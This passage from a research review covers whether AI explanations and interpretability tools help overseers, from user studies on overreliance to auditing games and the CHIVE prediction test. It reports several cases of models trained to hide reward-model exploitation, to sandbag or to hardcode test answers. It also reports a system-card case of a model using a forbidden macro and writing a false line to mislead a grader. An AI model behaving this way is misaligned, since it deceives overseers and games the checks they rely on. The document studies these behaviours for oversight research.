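2. She assigns participants to groups at random. One group sees only the model's answers, and another sees the same answers with explanations. A third group that works without the model shows whether the model helps at all.
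3. Participants do something that can be right or wrong, such as accepting or rejecting a diagnosis, giving their own, or pointing to the faulty step. Asking them whether the explanation helped is an optional extra.
4. The researcher counts how often each group accepts right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones, and reports the two rates separately.

Participants judged the same case twice in Hase and Bansal's experiment and in Hong and Roth's test with 28 students. Using separate groups avoids this. Some researchers also have participants decide alone before they see the model's answer, which lets the researchers count how often the answer turned a right decision into a wrong one.

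Suppose one group of physicians judges 1,000 of the heart model's diagnoses without explanations, and a second group judges the same 1,000 with explanations. The model gets 800 of them right (both counts are invented). There are only two possible diagnoses, so a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis is left with the correct one.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted, of 800 | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
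| Wrong diagnoses accepted, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| Correct final decisions, of 1,000 | 640 + 120 = 760 | 720 + 80 = 800 |

With explanations, the physicians' accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but they accept 120 wrong diagnoses instead of 80. They also become worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, accepting right ones only 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 40 points without explanations. Accuracy still rises because the explanations make them accept more diagnoses of both kinds, and the model is usually right. Reporting accuracy alone would therefore make the explanations look successful, even though the hospital could have reached the same 80% by accepting every diagnosis without a physician.

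The result also depends on how often the model is right. If it had been right about only 500 of the 1,000 patients, the same acceptance rates would have given 400 + 300 = 700 correct decisions without explanations and 450 + 200 = 650 with them. The explanations raise accuracy only if 0.10 × *r* is greater than 0.20 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of diagnoses that are right, so the model has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Two researchers who observed identical behaviour could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they chose different proportions of wrong outputs.

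Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. If rejected diagnoses go to a second physician, rejecting a correct one only takes extra time, so the 40 additional accepted errors matter much more than the 4-point gain.

### Why ratings and simplified tasks mislead

Asking people which explanations they trust, or having them predict the model's answers, is easier than testing their decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether these easier methods give the same results as testing decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food, with help from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

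The AI's explanation was either four photographs of plates it had identified as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. One list named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the simplified task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the similar photographs. In the second experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. They trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the photographs. A developer who followed these participants' preferences would have chosen the less helpful explanation. Preferences in the prediction task happened to favour the more helpful one, but nobody could have known that without running the second experiment.

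Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI and its explanation, whereas people making a decision may ignore both. A good simulatability score is therefore only indirect evidence that an explanation will help physicians catch errors. But the experiments compared only two kinds of explanation, so they show that the rankings can disagree, not how often.

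Watching people closely doesn't solve the problem either. In a third study, participants talked through their decisions aloud, which the researchers concluded may have made them think harder than usual.

Misleading explanations can also lead people to trust a model more than truthful ones do. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when the explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

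Ratings are better suited to measuring readability. In Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), groups of 25 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning got the lowest ratings for interpretability and the highest for mental demand. Nobody had to find a mistake, so the study doesn't show which kind of text would help a person check an answer.

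### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In many earlier experiments, explanations reportedly improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6% of the time, and the AI alone 87.0% of the time. When the AI is much more accurate than the people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content.

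Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so following it blindly would not improve their accuracy. By catching its mistakes, people could do better than they or the AI would alone. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

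People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanations had almost no effect, when they had made people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended.

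In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer made people rely more on wrong recommendations. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. Bansal and colleagues think that a reader who sees only the positive opening highlighted may stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

They then tried showing both sides only when the AI had low confidence. This did not significantly improve accuracy, although people's agreement with the AI showed signs of moving in the right direction.

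### The cost of checking an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to help decision-makers. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the decision-maker verify the AI's answer, and that describing the AI's reasoning isn't enough.

Fok and Weld argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method, which limits how much any explanation can help. Suppose a model tells a lawyer that a tenant may leave with 30 days' notice and cites clause 14 of a long lease. She can read the clause in a minute and see whether it gives the tenant that right. But if a model tells a judge that a defendant will probably commit another crime, citing his age and record, the judge can check the age and record, but no explanation lets him check what the defendant will do next year.

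On this account, an unfaithful explanation can be very useful. The model might have answered the lawyer from its memory of similar leases and found clause 14 only afterwards. The citation would misstate how the model reached its answer, but the lawyer could still use it to check the answer against the lease. The theory offers much less to an auditor who wants to know whether the model used a patient's race.

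Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. A physician who accepts a model's wrong diagnosis was wrong to rely on it if we judge by the outcome. Her strategy may still have been sensible if the model is usually more accurate than she is on such patients and she had no practical way to check the diagnosis.

Whether people check also depends on the effort involved. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), the researchers treat checking as a choice with costs and benefits, and they changed each in turn:

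- When the task itself was harder, people made use of the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction.
- When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose.
- When a correct answer earned a larger bonus, overreliance fell.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people would give up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. They conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

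Suppose one in ten of a model's diagnoses is wrong, and a physician considers catching an error worth 20 minutes of her time. A check that catches every error is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. If checking takes five minutes, she will accept the diagnosis without checking it. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile, while one that adds three pages of reading makes it even less worthwhile. A test that pays participants nothing for accuracy, or gives them far more time than they would have at work, may therefore measure a different level of overreliance than occurs in practice.

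### Full reasoning, summaries and plans

Most of this evidence predates chatbots that display their reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested such displays on 559 paid participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each person solved ten LSAT-style problems with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose five problems that the chatbot got right and five that it got wrong, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10.

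| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw summaries did no better than people who saw only answers, but they trusted the AI more. People who saw the full reasoning solved about 0.7 fewer problems but thought they had done as well as everyone else.

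The result for summaries is more reliable than the result for full reasoning, because the summary group and the answer-only group both used GPT-5. The full-reasoning group used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b instead, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning. That group also had to press a button to see each answer. The group's lower score could therefore come from the length of the reasoning, the model's writing style, or the different interface.

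Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. After each problem, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and on average their ratings were only about 5 to 7 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence (as a fraction) and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the groups scored 0.289 with answers only, 0.342 with full reasoning and 0.296 with summaries. All three did worse than someone who reported 50% confidence every time, who would have scored 0.25.

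People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. A hospital therefore can't rely on reviewers' descriptions of themselves to identify the careful ones.

A total score doesn't separate overreliance from underreliance. The full-reasoning group could have scored lower by accepting more of the chatbot's five wrong answers or by rejecting more of its five right ones. The participants' comments suggest that the group accepted more wrong answers, since 35% of its members described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's.

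The layout of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats, all written by GPT-5 for the same arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The researchers planted a single error in some of the texts and asked 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, to find the faulty step or report that there was none.

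| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct text | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain of thought backed by a majority of samples | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

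The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for checking. People located the planted error in 57.1% of these texts, compared with 95.5% of the simple chains of thought. They also raised more false alarms with the plan format. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations with visible structure, even though they check them less accurately.

The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. People found 90.5% of the errors in texts that broke the task into smaller problems, so this kind of structure did not hide errors. But the evidence about false alarms is limited. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats, so there were about 50 judgments per format, split between flawed and correct texts. False alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, and a difference that large would occur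 by chance about a quarter of the time.

Only some of the participants' opinions were misleading. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they chose the simple chain of thought most often, and they also gave it the highest rating for reliance. But their overall favourite was not the format they used best. A developer who has to rely on a survey should at least ask about the specific task.

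### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

An overseer may see a right answer with bad reasoning, or a wrong answer with reasoning that looks sound. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) created these combinations for moral judgments about everyday scenes. About 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each saw an image, a description, the AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view in the dataset. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error in the reasoning.

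| Flaw planted in the reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in proprietary models, appearing in 36% to 42% of the reasoning examined, although those models date from 2024.

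Park and colleagues argue that people scrutinise reasoning less when they agree with the verdict. The first row of the table suggests another interpretation. When the verdict was wrong, 27% of participants reported an error although the researchers had planted none, perhaps because they assumed that a bad conclusion must have a bad argument behind it. Subtracting the first row from the others gives a rough measure of how much each type of planted flaw raised the reporting rate. Contradictions raised it by 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong, and missing steps by 27 and 21. By this measure, participants noticed the planted flaws about equally well in both cases but were generally more inclined to report an error when they disagreed with the verdict.

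Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the reasoning without changing its content, by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". With a confident tone, the share of participants who reported an error in the reasoning fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict was right, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. A hesitant tone made little difference. They write that confidence inflates reliance, but their figures don't support this, because participants agreed with wrong verdicts about as much with the confident tone (2.46 out of 7 on average) as with the neutral one (2.52).

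Expressions of certainty did affect whether people accepted a model's answers in a fact-checking experiment. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people from Prolific each judge six answers from a language model, shown with correct or flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and some ended with an expression of doubt. The researchers added these sentences to correct and flawed reasoning alike, so the sentences gave no indication of the reasoning's quality. Participants still accepted 96% of answers with an expression of certainty, 91% with neither, and 84% with an expression of doubt.

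Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, which suggests that they noticed some of the flaws but may not have made better decisions as a result. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, and the flawed reasoning reaches the same conclusion despite placing the city in California. Anyone who rejected the answer because of this mistake would have rejected a true statement. Noticing bad reasoning is useful to an auditor, but in a case like this it would leave someone who only needs the right answer worse off.

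Neither experiment had a group that saw answers with no reasoning, so they don't show whether people would have done better without it.

### When people know something the model doesn't

A physician often knows things that aren't in the record, such as that a patient was out of breath after walking from the waiting room. A human overseer can add a lot in such cases if she acts on what she knows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people less likely to act on such knowledge.

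Their 752 participants, also from Prolific, acted as hiring managers. They saw ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, earning money for each correct decision. They judged each candidate first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the reasoning, and a third also saw an extensive version.

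For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, one for education and one for experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the factor with the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
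| Agreement with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All groups benefited from the extra rating, but the groups that saw reasoning benefited less. They also remained more willing to agree with the AI, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. Brief and extensive reasoning produced almost the same level of agreement.

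In the last row, the 3.2-point difference between the first and last columns slightly overstates how much seeing the reasoning lowered people's final accuracy. Seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good strategy, so the groups that saw it started higher and had less to gain.

A common recommendation is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. Fernandes and colleagues favour this rule, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best under it. In the hiring experiment, everyone followed the rule and the extra agreement still appeared. The rule may have reduced it, but we can't tell because the experiment had no group that skipped the first decision.

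### From crowd workers to trained auditors

None of these experiments tested professional auditors. Most participants were crowd workers who spent between a few minutes and an hour on an unfamiliar task, and those in the study by Lim and colleagues came from university classes. Auditors are trained, have more time, and are employed to find problems.

The work on effort gives some reason to expect auditors to do better than lay participants. Expertise makes many answers easier to check, and an auditor who could lose her job over a missed error has more to gain from checking than a worker who earns a few cents for a correct answer. If she can verify an output with her own knowledge, she would probably accept a wrong one less often than lay participants did, but her advantage is much smaller when nobody can easily verify the output.

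Chen and colleagues point out that in a setting like their hiring task, specialists may rely less on the AI because they trust their own knowledge, or more because its reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field. Experience didn't obviously help in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, where the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before scored 5.56 on average and the others scored 5.95. Buçinca and colleagues note evidence that people use mental shortcuts even in high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis.

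The direct solution is to test auditors, but the test needs enough wrong outputs to measure how often auditors accept them. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong outputs that auditors accept from 40% to 60%, as in the invented example. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each group needs about 97 judgments of wrong outputs. That requires about 194 judgments per group if half of the outputs are wrong, and about 970 if one in ten is wrong. Judgments by the same auditor tend to be similar, so even more are needed.

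Researchers therefore plant many more errors than auditors would see at work. The chatbot in the LSAT experiment was wrong half the time, and the food AI a quarter of the time. Someone who has just caught three mistakes will probably read the next explanation more carefully than someone who hasn't seen one for a month, so these tests may underestimate how much people overrely on a model that is nearly always right. A hospital could get a more realistic estimate by adding a few wrong diagnoses to its physicians' normal workload, showing explanations for a random half of them, and withdrawing each planted case before anyone treats a patient based on it.

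## Testing whether interpretability tools add to what the transcript shows

An auditor who distrusts a model's own account of its behaviour can use tools that read the model's activations. To measure whether a tool helps, researchers give the same job to one investigator with the tool and another without it. The difference in their success rates is the tool's *uplift*.

The result depends on what the investigator without the tool can see. Suppose an auditor asks why the heart model found no disease in a 45-year-old man, and a tool describes the activations as "younger patient, low risk". She could have guessed that from the patient's record. A fair comparison therefore gives the investigator without the tool the whole *transcript*, meaning the prompt, the model's response and any visible reasoning.

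### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, and investigators who don't know the quirk try to find it. Because the researchers planted the quirk, they can check the investigators' answers.

Marks and colleagues (2025) created the target for one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target exploits errors in its *reward model*, a second AI model that scores responses during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams that looked for the hidden objective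 found it.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run it repeatedly with AI agents as the investigators. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, an agent won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits were documented reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the activations that mentioned reward-model bias.

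This is a real improvement, but two details make it less impressive. The researchers had added a clause to the marking rules to credit evidence from the target's internals, which only agents with tools for reading them could supply. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders that read a later layer did not produce the revealing terms.

A game can also include unmodified models to test whether investigators raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In a trial round, investigators had 40 person-hours to examine five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were unmodified.

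### Fifty-six models with planted quirks

Results from a single target may not hold for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

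The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times for each combination of tool and target.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. The tool had another model write up to 100 varied text openings, then returned the target model's continuations of them.

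Tools that read or altered the target's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders, which list the concepts active in the model, helped little overall.

Interpretability tools helped in some cases. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 runs with the text-continuation tool. An auditor who compared the activation oracle only with chat would have wrongly concluded that the oracle was necessary.

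Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. For example, one target wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to this behaviour by listing features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Tools can also distract agents: those with summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries.

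All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. An agent with ten guesses also has an easier task than an auditor who has to tell a hospital what is wrong with its model.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces in its activations that ordinary behaviour doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested interpretability tools on odd behaviour that arose by itself. They collected it with an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

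1. The researchers run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that settles whether any single response shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response.
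4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep the cases with high scores.

A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars.

One such investigation traced Gemma-3-27B's error about the function randomNum to the parameter names max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator tested several possible causes besides the names.

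Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims for a prediction test. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid labels that depended on random variation, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The table applies these thresholds to some of the randomNum experiments, with counts calculated from the published percentages where necessary.

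| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error, of 30 | Change, in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 | 83 | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 13 | 43 | Not used |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 17 | 30 | Not used |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 22 | 13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 | 7 | False |

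The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each of these edits worth trying. The experiments are also more trustworthy than the investigator's written conclusions. Its report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they used only the measured changes as labels. (They also used the experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour.)

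For Gemma, they started with 4,433 claims. They reduced these to 1,294 by removing claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose edit changed several things at once and claims whose result they could not reproduce, and by balancing true and false claims.

### No uplift over reading the transcript

The predictor in the main test was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the *transcript-only baseline*, it had no tools. In the other conditions, it could use one tool up to five times. Depending on the condition, it could question an activation oracle about a chosen part of the transcript, or select positions in the transcript for a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder to describe. This is a form of counterfactual simulatability, with the tool's output as the explanation.

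The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for Gemma, including two repeats with predictors from other companies.

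| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse.

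The natural-language autoencoder did change Opus's predictions, lowering accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raising it on false claims from 74% to 81%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which is right for false claims and wrong for true ones.

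A null result can come from using a tool badly, so the researchers tried many other setups. They let the predictor consult each tool 2 or 10 times instead of 5, and had the two autoencoders cover 16 or 64 positions at a time instead of 32. The tools' effect on AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and no setting gave a statistically significant gain. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every position at once. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools still produced no uplift after these changes, or when the researchers switched the explained model to Qwen3-8B or restored the claims they had removed.

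The result is also credible because the four researchers who obtained it had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail. All four had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder.

### Why the tools did not help

Each claim in the test is about a cause, such as parameter names causing an error. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour. It found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every position in the transcript, including those the predictor had not selected, raised the figure only to 1.2%.

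A second search, for weaker clues, found at least one description that supported the link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the clues to that predictor raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

An autoencoder's descriptions can help or mislead a predictor, and in one case they helped. A user pasted in code that a program had reconstructed from a finished application, and Gemma wrongly explained one odd expression as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code. The transcript-only predictor gave a probability of 0.25 to the claim that Gemma would give the same wrong explanation if it saw the expression alone. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation without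 mentioning reconstructed code, which suggested a memorised association. With these descriptions, the probability rose to 0.72, and the claim was true.

In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to his fame. It lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default removed the behaviour. The descriptions were plausible and related to the topic, but they led the predictor away from a cause visible in the prompt.

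These tools are better suited to finding planted quirks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested their oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. If the activations contain the concept "moon" when nobody has mentioned the moon, an investigator has an obvious lead. Gemma's error with randomNum offers no such lead because the names max and min are already in the prompt, so the investigator has to find out which of many visible features mattered.

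This explains how the same tools can succeed in auditing games and fail here. It also means an auditor should not take success with a planted quirk as evidence that the tool can explain why a deployed model made a strange mistake.

### When the model's reasoning does not reveal the cause

Most of these tests used models without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. The transcript-only predictor did better, with an AUROC of 0.87, plausibly because it could read the reasoning. The tools again added nothing, even on claims the predictor had been unsure about.

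However, the reasoning omitted some of the causes. One prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Its position had therefore mattered far more than its popularity.

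In another prompt, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed Wilson as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, the chain of thought did not discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the number to 3 of 30, which suggests that what the model had learned about the real Wilson was overriding the request.

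The *Phineas and Ferb* reasoning cites a wrong cause, as in many planted-hint tests, but nobody had planted a hint here. In most responses, the Wilson reasoning makes no false claim about the cause, yet a reader could not have predicted the portrayal from it. These selected examples don't show how often either problem occurs, but they do show that an overseer with the full chain of thought may still need to edit the prompt to find out what the model responded to.

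### Questions that no prompt edit can answer

Anyone who can run the model can check a CHIVE claim by making the edit, so answering the questions in this test doesn't require an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and describe the test as a proxy. Developers use these tools on questions whose answers nobody can check, so researchers have to measure the tools' reliability on questions with known answers. Failure on these easier questions suggests, but does not prove, that a tool will fail on the harder ones.

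Another reservation is that the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues contrast these with the conduct examined in system cards (developers' published reports on new models), such as writing code to fool a grader. They suggest that a model may represent such conduct more distinctly, which would make it easier for the tools to detect, but the CHIVE results cannot show whether it does.

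System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Some evidence suggests that the tools can detect such beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven. They also altered the model's activations along a direction linked to being tested, and the signs became more or less frequent as expected. This is good evidence that the readings track something about the model's suspicion, although they warn against treating the readings as exact measurements.

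Knowing what a model believed does not establish why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the claim about permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate. That condition is a causal claim, and their test found no uplift for causal claims. A tool may also detect a belief that the model formed only after acting. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only "suggestive evidence", and recommend checking them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

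Defenders of the tools can answer that the tools are meant to suggest causes for investigators to test. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

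To see whether a tool was necessary for such discoveries, Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes. Each model listed its five best guesses, ten times per behaviour. For every behaviour, the cause the tool had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the case for the tool, but the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have emphasised the relevant details, whereas an investigator facing a new behaviour wouldn't know which details were relevant.

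Most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't used one. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the code can see that the line is false, so the tool may have added only the idea that the model had a grader in mind. A developer could measure what the tool adds by having one investigator write down her conclusions from the transcript alone before a second investigator, working separately, sees both the transcript and the tool's output.

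## Training models to give more useful explanations

If tools that read a model's activations add little information beyond the transcript, a developer can try to train the model to write better explanations, using a usefulness score as the reward. Training then favours explanations that let a reader correctly predict the model's behaviour. But the score can also rise without the explanations improving. The model's answers may become easier to predict, its explanations may cover only the topics that usually come up in the test questions, or its wording may become suited to one particular AI reader.

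### Rewarding correct predictions

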